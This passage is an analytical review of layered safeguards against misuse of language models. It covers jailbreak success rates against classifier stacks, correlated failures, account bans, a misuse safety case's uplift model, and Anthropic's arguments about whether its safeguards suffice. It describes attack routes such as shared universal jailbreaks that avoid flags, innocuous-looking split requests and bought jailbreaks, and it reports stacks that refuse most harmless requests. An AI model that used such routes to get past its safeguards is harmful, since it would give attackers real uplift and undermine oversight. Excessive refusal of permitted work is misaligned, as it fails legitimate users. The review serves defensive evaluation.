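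A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama-2, the probe midway through the network blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the probe's results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. A conditional miss rate is more useful here because it measures how often the probe fails to stop prompts that the model itself would have answered harmfully.

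### What the assembled stack let through

To measure the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the genetic search to attack several complete stacks. They compared the results with an estimate a developer could make from single-layer tests, by counting the behaviours that got past every layer when each was tested on its own. This estimate allows for overlap, so it is more cautious than the product rule. The table also gives the product of the single-layer rates for comparison.

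| Stack around Vicuna | Product of single-layer rates | Behaviours that beat every layer separately | Measured on the assembled stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| The two probes | 55% | 67% | 74.7% | 72.7% |

The six-layer stack let through four times as many attempts as the product rule predicts. Much of that error comes from the way people test single layers. Each test includes the model behind the safeguard, and Vicuna on its own resists 26 per cent of attempts. Multiplying six such results counts the model's resistance six times. If all six filters blocked nothing, 74 per cent of attempts would still succeed in each test, and the product rule would predict that only 16 per cent get through the full stack. A developer who tests classifiers with a refusal-trained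 model behind them and then multiplies the results would make the same mistake.

The more cautious estimate of attack success was also too low, by ten percentage points for the six-layer stack and about seven to nine for each of the four pairs tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between layers, but chance could explain most of the gap for the pairs. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on 74 per cent of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.620, both would succeed on only about 67 per cent. That matches the estimate for the two probes, which blocked nothing. An attack that fails on a behaviour in one run may succeed in the next, so counting only the behaviours on which it succeeded in every run makes the stack look safer than it is, even if the layers don't interact.

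Whichever explanation is right, a developer who relied on the estimate would have claimed too much. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six layers together reduced the attacker's success from 64.7 per cent to 57.3 per cent, less than half the improvement that the cautious estimate predicted. With all seven layers, the difference between the estimate and the measurement was too small to be meaningful, because the guard model had already stopped nearly every attack.

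In the second round, on Llama-2, the estimate was again too low. The six layers other than the guard together let through 6.3 per cent of attempts, against an estimate of 1.3 per cent, while the best of the six by itself let through 5.3 per cent. All seven layers together stopped all 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack within their search budget, not as a miss rate of zero. Even if all 300 attempts were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1 per cent.

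Correlations between pairs were too unstable on Llama-2 to interpret. The unprotected model failed on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, and agreement between two unprotected runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504. Difficulty accounted for 34 per cent of the association on Llama-2, compared with 71 per cent on Vicuna, so the Vicuna figure does not hold even for another model of the same size.

### A different attack reverses the ranking

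The attack driven by a language model got past the guard model on 19 per cent of attempts, against 3 per cent for the genetic search, although it had about a thirtieth of the search budget. With fewer tries it was weaker against everything else, so extra effort cannot explain its greater success against the guard. The guard therefore no longer seemed to be the only layer worth keeping, as it had after the genetic search.

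The guard seems to have contributed little. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that 81 per cent of these attempts failed, but the same attack also failed on 78 per cent of attempts against Vicuna with no safeguard. The comparison is rough because the attack searched for prompts separately in each case. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search, held the language-model attack to a 7 per cent success rate, the lowest for any safeguard.

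A developer who had tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. The size of the correlations also depends on the attack, so Alotaibi and Ahmed say that any such figure is specific to a particular combination of stack, attacker and protected model. Under the language-model attack, two unprotected runs had a correlation of only 0.296, and pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.033 to 0.326. As before, no pair was clearly more correlated than the unprotected runs, so the absence of a detectable shared mechanism is not specific to one attack.

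### Harmless requests that the stack refuses

False refusals also add up across a stack, because any layer can refuse a legitimate request. On 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful behaviours, Vicuna alone refused 8 per cent. With the guard model it refused 26 per cent, and with the refusal-priming prompt 39 per cent. Taken individually, at least one of the seven safeguards refused 60 per cent of the requests, but the assembled stack refused 83 per cent. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests chosen to provoke excessive caution, these last two figures were 90 per cent and 99.5 per cent.

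When safeguards tend to refuse the same harmless requests, users face fewer refusals overall. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, they would have turned away 81 per cent of the matched set, but their overlap lowered the predicted total to 60 per cent. The assembled stack lost that advantage because it also refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. This is probably because the priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model responds, so the layers affect one another. Run-to-run luck may explain the gap between predicted and actual results on the attack side, but it can't explain the gap in refusals of harmless requests, which was identical in all three rounds of a test where nobody was searching for better prompts.

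The guard model, the best single safeguard in the stack, let through 3 per cent of the genetic search's attempts on its own and refused 26 per cent of the matched harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards made no measurable difference to the share of attempts let through, but raised the share of harmless requests refused to 83 per cent. No company could sell a service that refused so many harmless requests, and a commercial developer would presumably tune the layers to refuse far fewer. That would change the layers' miss rates and perhaps how much their misses overlap, which is another reason to test the stack in the form that users will meet.

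### Other tests of combined classifiers

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of fifteen defences, including filters placed before and after the model. Two guard models that check finished answers cut the success of five representative attacks by 67.0 and 70.8 per cent when used separately, and by 83.7 per cent when used together. If their failures had been independent, the combined reduction would have been about 90 per cent. Adding a third guard model raised the measured reduction to only 86.7 per cent, and adding a fourth raised it to 87.6 per cent.

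Combining defences at different positions worked better. A pair of input filters and a pair of output guards scored 82.3 and 83.7 per cent separately and 94.6 per cent together. Even so, roughly twice as many attacks succeeded as would have if the two pairs failed independently. These comparisons are approximate because the percentages are averages over several attacks and two models, and each attack had several tries at each goal. Luo and Han also chose attacks that had succeeded against unprotected models and did not adapt them to the defences. They warn that picking the best defence at each stage gives the best overall stack only if the stages are independent.

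Attackers can do more when they target the safeguards as a whole. In their survey of earlier work, Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers have defeated a complete safeguard pipeline this way.

Anthropic has published one measurement of how classifiers' scores correlate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares an activation probe with two separate classifiers of different sizes, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was lower than that between the two separate classifiers' scores. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the correlation was probably lower because the probe uses a different representation of the conversation. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's blocked more attacks than either did alone.

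This supports mixing methods, but the correlation is between scores on a fixed collection of old attacks, not between misses when an attacker adapts to both classifiers. That difference could matter, since one of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack separated harmful from harmless requests well until an attack adapted to it. The correlation also ranks the pairs without showing that the classifiers in any pair are independent.

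### Judges and rules that check an agent's actions

Yang measured how the layers that check an AI agent's actions fail together. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. All the layers examined the same actions, and no attacker adapted to any layer.

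Two judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions that needed blocking, or 10.5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but both judges missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2 per cent. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about 49 per cent of the time. The rule layer and one of these judges together missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent, even though the rules alone were less accurate than the judge.

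Using judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. Three of the original four judges came from one vendor, and pairs of these three counted as 1.21 to 1.32 independent layers on Yang's scale, where 2 would mean fully independent errors. Yang added a judge from a third vendor and carefully recorded which model answered each call. Pairs of this judge with each of the original four counted as 1.31 to 1.43 layers, only slightly more than the single-vendor pairs.

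A layer's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it improved the stack. Yang added rules for cloud systems to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate by a fifth. The stack did not improve, because at least one judge in every group of three already caught each of the newly blocked actions. When referrals to a human did not count as stopping an action, the original rules caught many more of the dangerous actions that three judges missed than a fourth judge did.

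One judge's miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they did not, and the choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Anyone measuring a misuse stack has to make the same choice when a classifier flags a conversation for later review without blocking it.

The good result for rules has limits too. Yang set a formal test for independence in advance, and the rule layer did not pass it. The data were too sparse to rule out a moderate association, so Yang claims only that no correlation was detected. The rule layer missed 53 per cent of a collection of actions involving cloud systems, which the rules were not written for. Every layer missed most of the risky commands in another team's collection, and pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

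### What carries over to misuse safeguards

Yang's results apply to misuse safeguards only by analogy. The judges resemble the classifiers and the refusal-trained model in a commercial stack, since all of these are language models, or built from them, that assess text for danger. A dangerous request that fools one of them is therefore probably more likely to fool the others. But Yang's judges were general chat models that were all given the same short command, while an output classifier also receives the answer and is trained specifically for the task. The figure of 5.2 per cent therefore can't be applied to such a system.

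The rule layer is harder to replicate for weapons requests. A command that deletes a database contains recognisable words, but someone seeking help with a weapon can phrase a question in countless ways, many of them identical to legitimate scientific questions. A list of forbidden patterns would probably either miss most such requests or block many researchers. The pairing seems to have worked because the rules and the judges depend on different features of an action, and that principle may carry over. Identity checks could plausibly fill the rules' role because clever wording does not defeat them, but this would need to be measured.

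The attackers are another difference. Yang's test had none, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that evades all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers, but only in single-turn conversations and against models far weaker than those developers worry about.

### Account enforcement and identity checks

None of these four studies measured account enforcement or identity checks. A search found no research papers that measure either one together with classifiers, although developers may have such figures. Companies cite these layers as part of their protection, so the missing measurements concern a good deal of what a sufficiency claim relies on.

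Experiments usually leave out account bans. Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each behaviour, with no risk of being banned. On a commercial service, someone who sent hundreds of suspicious requests might be banned long before finding one that worked, so the measured success rates could be too high for a service with active enforcement. Bans might be less effective against the language-model attack, which made a median of only 24 tries per behaviour.

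Enforcement can also interfere with outside tests of the other layers. Luo and Han left the most advanced commercial models out of their main experiments partly because providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, which would have made results differ between runs. A study of enforcement would have to measure that change by following simulated attackers over many sessions and recording how many harmful answers each obtained before losing access and how quickly each got back in.

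## Combining layers as effort the attacker must spend

A determined person whose account is banned can open another, but doing so takes time. Finding a prompt that gets past a classifier also takes time. A developer can therefore measure both safeguards in days and add the days up, without estimating what share of attempts either one stops. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) develops this idea into a full method that follows the five steps of the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one describes what a hypothetical developer would do, so its numbers are illustrative.

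Without safeguards, the hypothetical developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that the safeguarded assistant does not raise expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year, above a chosen threshold. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates that train the system to resist new jailbreaks.

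Existing policies may not include a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no numerical thresholds for deployment safeguards in the policy that sets Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. To use the method, a developer would first have to decide how much expected harm a phrase such as "low risk" allows.

### From harmful requests to a curve

Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of a project. The mix should match what a real attacker would ask. The staff who build the safeguards must not see this set, because they might tune the safeguards to it.

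The red team then tries to obtain the answers. It consists of participants in a public bounty programme and contractors the developer hires for their skill at evading safeguards. The contractors receive a wage and a bonus for success, but they hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might not want to delay a release. All the testers may phrase requests as they like, take them in any order and use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.

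For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. A curve that stays low means the tester worked for a long time and obtained little. The developer combines the curves into one distribution and extends it beyond the length of the test.

In the main evaluation, testers try to get past refusal training and the classifiers together, so the curves already reflect any overlap between those layers' failures. A prompt that gets past all of them produces an answer and shortens the measured time, so nobody has to estimate how correlated the failures are.

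### Why bans get a separate test

Testers are exempt from account bans. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that evaluating every safeguard at once is often too difficult. Clymer and colleagues add that repeated bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more.

In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever they would have been banned and adds time to their score. To find out how much time to add, a separate red team tries to get past the identity checks and regain access. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

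The number of bans comes from the main evaluation, so a tester whose prompts raise no flags receives no penalty. This preserves the link between classifiers and bans, which multiplying miss rates would lose. The time added per ban is less certain, and could be too high for an attacker who learns from the first ban how to return quickly or who buys a batch of accounts in advance.

Testing can miss the effect of daily safeguard updates, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests within hours, while a real attacker might need only a few answers a day and lose the jailbreak to an update overnight. In the example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled three requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the updates properly, the developer can give variations of one jailbreak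 to several testers and see how long each one works.

### Turning effort into expected harm

The curves show how long evasion takes but not whether the delay would put anyone off. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to estimate that. It compares expected harm when the safeguarded assistant is available with expected harm when there is no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

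R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

U is the extra expected harm per year that the assistant causes. R_post is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant, and R_none is the expected harm without any assistant. The expected number of attempts per year is a, and D is the expected damage from each success. The time an attacker invests is t, which has probability density f(t). An attempt that lasts for time t succeeds with probability p_post(t) with the safeguarded assistant and p_none(t) without any assistant. Each integral averages the probability of success over the time attackers invest.

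The red team's results enter through another equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards, r is the number of requests the attacker has completed, and Q is the number of requests a novice completes per day without safeguards. Without safeguards, r requests would take r/Q days. E(r) is the number of extra days it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, including time lost to bans. An attacker who faces safeguards reaches the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but E(r) days later.

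The paper's equation for R_none has p_pre where p_none belongs. This appears to be a slip, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the chance of success with no assistant and then leave it out of the equations. As printed, the equation would subtract the harm done with an unsafeguarded assistant. Safeguards only delay attackers in this model, so the uplift could never be positive.

### An illustrative calculation

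The following numbers are invented. A project takes 12 working days with an assistant that has no safeguards and involves 50 requests. Getting each request past the safeguards takes two hours, which adds 12.5 eight-hour days. The attacker is also banned ten times and loses half a day each time, which adds 5 days and brings the total to 29.5. Without an assistant, the project would take 40 days.

Attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 days, so the share willing to work for at least t days is e^(−t/15). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that everyone who finishes the work succeeds and nobody succeeds earlier.

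| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Uplift over no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 7% | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 | 45% | 38 points |
| All safeguards working | 29.5 | 14% | 7 points |
| Shared universal jailbreak, bans still work | 17 | 32% | 25 points |
| Shared universal jailbreak that also avoids flags | 12 | 45% | 38 points |

The safeguards reduce successes from 45 to 14 out of 100 attempts, and 7 of those 14 would have happened without the assistant.

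These figures come from adding up days of effort, which is very similar to multiplying miss rates. With an exponential distribution, adding days to the project has the same effect as multiplying shares of attackers. The 12.5 days of evasion leave 43 per cent of those who would otherwise have finished, and the 5 days of bans leave 72 per cent of those remaining. The product is 31 per cent, which accounts for the drop from 45 to 14. The calculation is right only if attackers have to spend the full time on both.

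A universal jailbreak that attackers share is a common cause of failure because it removes the effort of evasion from all 50 requests at once. If log review still flags the accounts, the bans still add 5 days and 32 per cent of attackers persist. If the jailbreak also avoids the flags, there are no bans, and the share who persist returns to 45 per cent, the same as with no safeguards. Even if the ban test had perfectly measured the time needed to regain access, the estimate would then be wrong, because nobody gets banned.

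The share of attackers who persist also depends on how much they differ in the time they need. If half of them could evade the safeguards immediately and the other half needed 25 days, the average would still be 12.5 days, but 19 per cent would persist instead of 14. Eckhardt and Lee found the same kind of error in averaging over inputs of unequal difficulty. Clymer and colleagues avoid some of this error by keeping a separate curve for each tester and treating E(r) as a random quantity, but a developer who put only the average evasion time into the model would lose that protection.

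The result is also very sensitive to attackers' patience. If they were willing to work for 60 days on average, the safeguards would reduce the share who persist only from 82 to 61 per cent. No red team can measure patience, so experts on the threat have to estimate its distribution by judgement. The model also treats patience as independent of skill, so if the most patient attackers are also the best at evading safeguards, more of them will finish than it predicts.

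### What effort looks like across real models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured part of this effort in money. They ran a random search with a toolkit of widely accessible techniques and estimated the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. In July 2026, finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. Across the models, costs varied more than a hundredfold.

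On Grok 4.5, combinations of techniques guided by experts were about twelve times as likely as random combinations to be universal jailbreaks (385 of 500, compared with 63 of 1,000). A developer who tested with random search alone would therefore greatly overestimate the effort a skilled attacker needs. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so their minimum costs for the stronger models do not apply to someone who uses adaptive attacks.

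Timm and colleagues point out that attackers who fail with one model can move to another. If a rival's equally capable assistant is easy to jailbreak, attackers already have its help, so the uplift model's baseline, R_none, should include it. The new assistant then adds less harm, even though the total danger is no lower. A developer that calculated R_none this way could meet its own threshold partly because a competitor's safeguards were poor.

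### Which assumptions can err on the safe side

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

One assumption is that a novice must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to succeed. If shorter attempts could plausibly succeed, the developer can lower the cut-off and count more attempts. Another assumption is that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly. Choosing a high number makes the annual estimate more cautious, but it does not show what happens if many attackers start in the same week.

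The model also treats attempts as independent of each other. This may not matter much for expected harm. If each of 100 attempts has a 14 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 14 even if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, although the worst years will be worse. The more serious problem is that one attacker's discovery can raise everyone else's chance of success, which would make 14 per cent too low. Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by letting testers look for jailbreaks online and buy them.

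A stronger assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. An assistant might also encourage people who would never have tried, or help them do more damage. SaferAI's method for estimating AI risk, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), allows for this by separating four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models of cyber attacks and estimates how AI changes each factor.

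Raising the number of attempts in Clymer and colleagues' equations does not fully solve the problem, because the same number appears in both R_post and R_none. Suppose that an assistant raises attempts from 10 to 20 a year, and that each attempt has a 14 per cent chance of success with the assistant and a 7 per cent chance without it. Expected successes rise from 0.7 to 2.8 a year, an increase of 2.1. Using 20 attempts in both terms gives an increase of only 1.4. The developer would need a separate number of attempts for each term.

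The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers can change their requests, skip the ones the assistant resists most, or look for those answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines how attackers can get help with a harmful task through requests that appear innocuous. Such requests could reduce the time spent on evasion and avoid the flags that lead to bans. The main evaluation covers some of this, because testers can divide or rephrase requests and start with the easiest, but it will miss any tactics the testers do not think of.

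The last assumption is that attackers complete a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from any more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number at an upper bound, which is cautious when it determines how many answers testers may collect before the next safeguard update. In the equation for p_post, however, a low number is safer if the rest of the model stays the same. In the illustrative project, assuming 100 requests instead of 50 would double the evasion time to 25 days and cut the share of attackers who persist from 14 to 6 per cent, even without counting extra bans. If the attackers needed only 50 answers, the developer would have underestimated the risk.

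### One month to correct a failure

Safeguards can weaken after release, because far more people then look for jailbreaks and some share what they find. In the safety case, the developer therefore continues the red-team tests throughout deployment and updates the risk estimate. If the developer predicts from this estimate that risk will cross the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, as a placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

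They use a simulation to check whether a one-month correction is fast enough. Attackers begin their projects at random times, and at a set time a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. Attackers already partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as an unsafeguarded assistant allows. With the example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak, so a correction that takes one month would leave the developer about two months to notice the problem.

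The delay occurs because the simulated projects take a long time. In the illustrative project above, an attacker who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would finish in 12 working days, well before the end of the month. A developer using the method would have to base the correction period on its own estimate of how quickly an attacker could finish.

The simulation assumes that once the jailbreak appears, the assistant becomes as helpful as one without safeguards. This is cautious, though perhaps only slightly, because a jailbreak might make the assistant's answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The simulation also assumes that an attacker's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant available to them.

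The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which is less cautious. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who had been waiting for one, and risk would then rise faster. A developer could add a surge of new attempts to the simulation, but experts would have to guess its size.

The month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so attackers who keep a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for much longer. Repairs can also be late, as Anthropic found with privately discovered jailbreaks, but the developer can restrict access in the meantime.

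Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for judging the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A public technique gets the highest score for ease of discovery, while one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. The sum of these scores sets a minimum severity level from 0 to 4. Staff can raise the level if they judge that combining the jailbreak with other unrepaired weaknesses makes it materially more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in time, whereas this scale rates it using bands and judgement.

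### Harms that need few requests and other limits

Clymer and colleagues say that their method is difficult to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers. In the illustrative project, reducing the requests from 50 to two would cut the evasion time from 12.5 days to four hours. If no attackers were banned, 43 per cent would persist, compared with 45 per cent without safeguards. The safeguards would have almost no effect on the outcome, even though each request would be as hard as before. Harms that happen quickly are also a problem because the developer may have no time to respond, and Clymer and colleagues leave these for future work.

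Harms with many possible routes are also difficult to test for, since no set of test requests can cover every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a route that is especially easy for attackers or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that route, the developer can argue that the others are even harder. This argument needs evidence or expert judgement that the chosen route is among the easiest.

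Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution when a decision depends on its details. Making every parameter conservative doesn't fully solve the problem, because it could cause repeated false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. In the illustrative project, changing only the average patience from 15 to 60 days raises the share of attackers who persist despite the safeguards from 14 to 61 per cent. Two careful developers with identical red-team results could therefore reach opposite decisions because they assumed different levels of patience.

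The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI generally concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to release, whereas in aerospace or nuclear power the case covers design decisions from the start of development until the system is retired. The misuse case partly meets this objection because testing continues after release, but its main argument does not cover training decisions, such as removing dangerous material from the data. Feakins and colleagues also criticise attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. In the misuse case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence that the six assumptions and the expert estimates are conservative.

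Murray and colleagues point out that when a safety case assigns probabilities to its claims, high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the probabilities often assume the claims are independent. Clymer and colleagues don't assign such probabilities, but their argument rests on eleven lowest-level claims. If a developer were 95 per cent sure of each and treated them as independent, the chance that all eleven were true would be 57 per cent. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent. Overlapping errors weaken a set of safeguards but help this argument, because it fails if any claim is false and so is more likely to hold when the errors coincide.

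## How Anthropic argues that its safeguards suffice

Clymer and colleagues' method produces a numerical estimate of expected harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it saw no way to derive such an estimate from solid real-world statistics, so in its safeguards report it instead considered whether there were significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm.

### What counts as a significant obstacle

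Anthropic acknowledged that others might read its policy more strictly, as requiring protection on every path, including very unlikely ones, or safeguards that never fail on the main ones. It rejected both readings because the policy already provided for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if the defences had to be perfect. Anthropic also explained that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it had promised to change that.

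This makes the standard easier to meet and harder to check. Increasing the time a jailbreak takes from minutes to 50 hours is clearly a significant obstacle compared with the past, but whether 50 hours is enough depends on who is attacking, and the standard sets no minimum. The standard's baseline is more demanding, because Anthropic counts any harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023, so it can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's weaker ones.

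The argument also rests on the assumptions that attackers need dozens of answers over weeks or months and that they want the kinds of weapon the classifiers cover. Anthropic based these assumptions on advice from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of outside experts. Its main analysis provisionally excluded any novice who could get a good plan in one short session and carry it out alone. The company keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid encouraging misuse, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind either assumption.

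### What the tests measured

The main evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

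Participants attacked a running system, so the result already includes any overlap between the failures of its parts, and Anthropic did not have to multiply the parts' separate failure rates. But four out of 339 can't be read as the rate at which the system misses attacks, because some participants may have stopped when they lost interest. A sample of four is also too small to show much about how fast the best attackers could work.

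Fifty hours is about six working days, a small part of a project that lasts months. The larger obstacle may be that a universal jailbreak did not work automatically on each new question. People who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. If 40 further questions took three hours each, they would add 120 hours, or 15 working days. The work would be harder for a real attacker, who would have no grader to confirm that an answer was good enough.

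Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks earned about 69 per cent as many points for detail as a model without safeguards. The company described the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher, although the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one question, with 4.8 points against 4.4. It conceded that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on once they reached the pass mark.

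Anthropic tested this more directly in a small trial, which asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

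Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers in the public challenge were not the ones it deployed. The deployed versions were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the safeguards report, the deployed classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, whereas the challenge was about chemical ones.

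For the versions it was about to release, Anthropic relied mostly on automated tests. The classifiers blocked 64.6 per cent of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3 per cent of a set about virology, and all the prompts from an internal trial on planning a biological attack. A prompt counted as blocked if a classifier stopped either the prompt or the model's answer, so the figures measure the input and output checks together. The two question sets were designed to exclude the most dangerous material, so the lower figures are less worrying than they look. The internal trial is closer to the real threat, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts it contained.

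Another test applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent, so about 30 got through. That rate doesn't show whether many of those 30 used the same technique. A single technique that worked on all 25 questions would be a universal jailbreak, and it could account for 25 of the 30 misses.

Anthropic then compared the new classifiers with the older system, which had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming. On successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty (a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks), the older system blocked 93.1 per cent and the new one 98.3 per cent. This is some evidence that the smaller classifiers are no weaker, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new classifiers.

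### How quickly retraining can close a gap

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so its case also depended on repairing the classifiers quickly. It tested this kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split into an older and a newer half. Language models wrote variations on the attacks in the older half, and the company retrained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of the attacks in the newer half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent.

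This is good evidence that a repair can stop attacks it was not trained on, but weaker evidence that it can stop attackers who adapt, because the people who wrote the newer prompts had never tried to get past the retrained classifier. If the two halves were equal in size, about 42 of the newer prompts still worked, and an attacker could start from those.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting a new version into service could take days. The repair also made the classifier more likely to block ordinary users by mistake. On a set of difficult biology questions, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless biology would correct this.

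### Seven routes to lasting help

To reach its overall judgement, Anthropic considers seven ways someone might obtain lasting help and gives reasons for thinking that each is rare or unlikely. It does not combine the results above into one number. Two of the seven routes involve stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a private copy. The table compares Anthropic's judgements about the routes with those in the February 2026 Risk Report.

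| Route | What stands in the way | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers, then discovery and repair | Available one day in 5 to 10, or less | Rare |
| 2. Find a private one | Classifiers, and other people finding it first | Unlikely | Plausible, but few exist |
| 3. Buy a private one | As for route 2, plus the risk of detection during the purchase | Unlikely | Unlikely |
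| 4. Exploit a trusted user's exemption | Vetting, monitoring of exempt users, searches for leaked credentials | Unlikely | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| 5. Steal the weights | Security controls | Very hard for the vast majority of attackers | Very hard for the majority |
| 6. Use weights that someone else stole | Security controls, and shutting down the copy | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 7. Ask only innocent-looking questions | Classifiers that look for this tactic | Unlikely | Unlikely |

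Routes 1, 2, 3 and 7 depend on the same classifiers, so if those are weaker than Anthropic believes, four of its seven judgements are too optimistic. Account bans appear in none of the seven arguments. Refusal training is part of the defence, but Anthropic gives it little weight because the company accepts that widely known jailbreaks defeat such training in most models.

### One day in five to ten

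Only the first route has a number attached. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. It did not show a calculation, but a share of this kind depends on two quantities:

share of days open = days each jailbreak keeps working / average days between new jailbreaks

The formula assumes that one jailbreak stops working before the next appears. If each jailbreak works for five days and a new one appears every 50 days, the formula gives 10 per cent.

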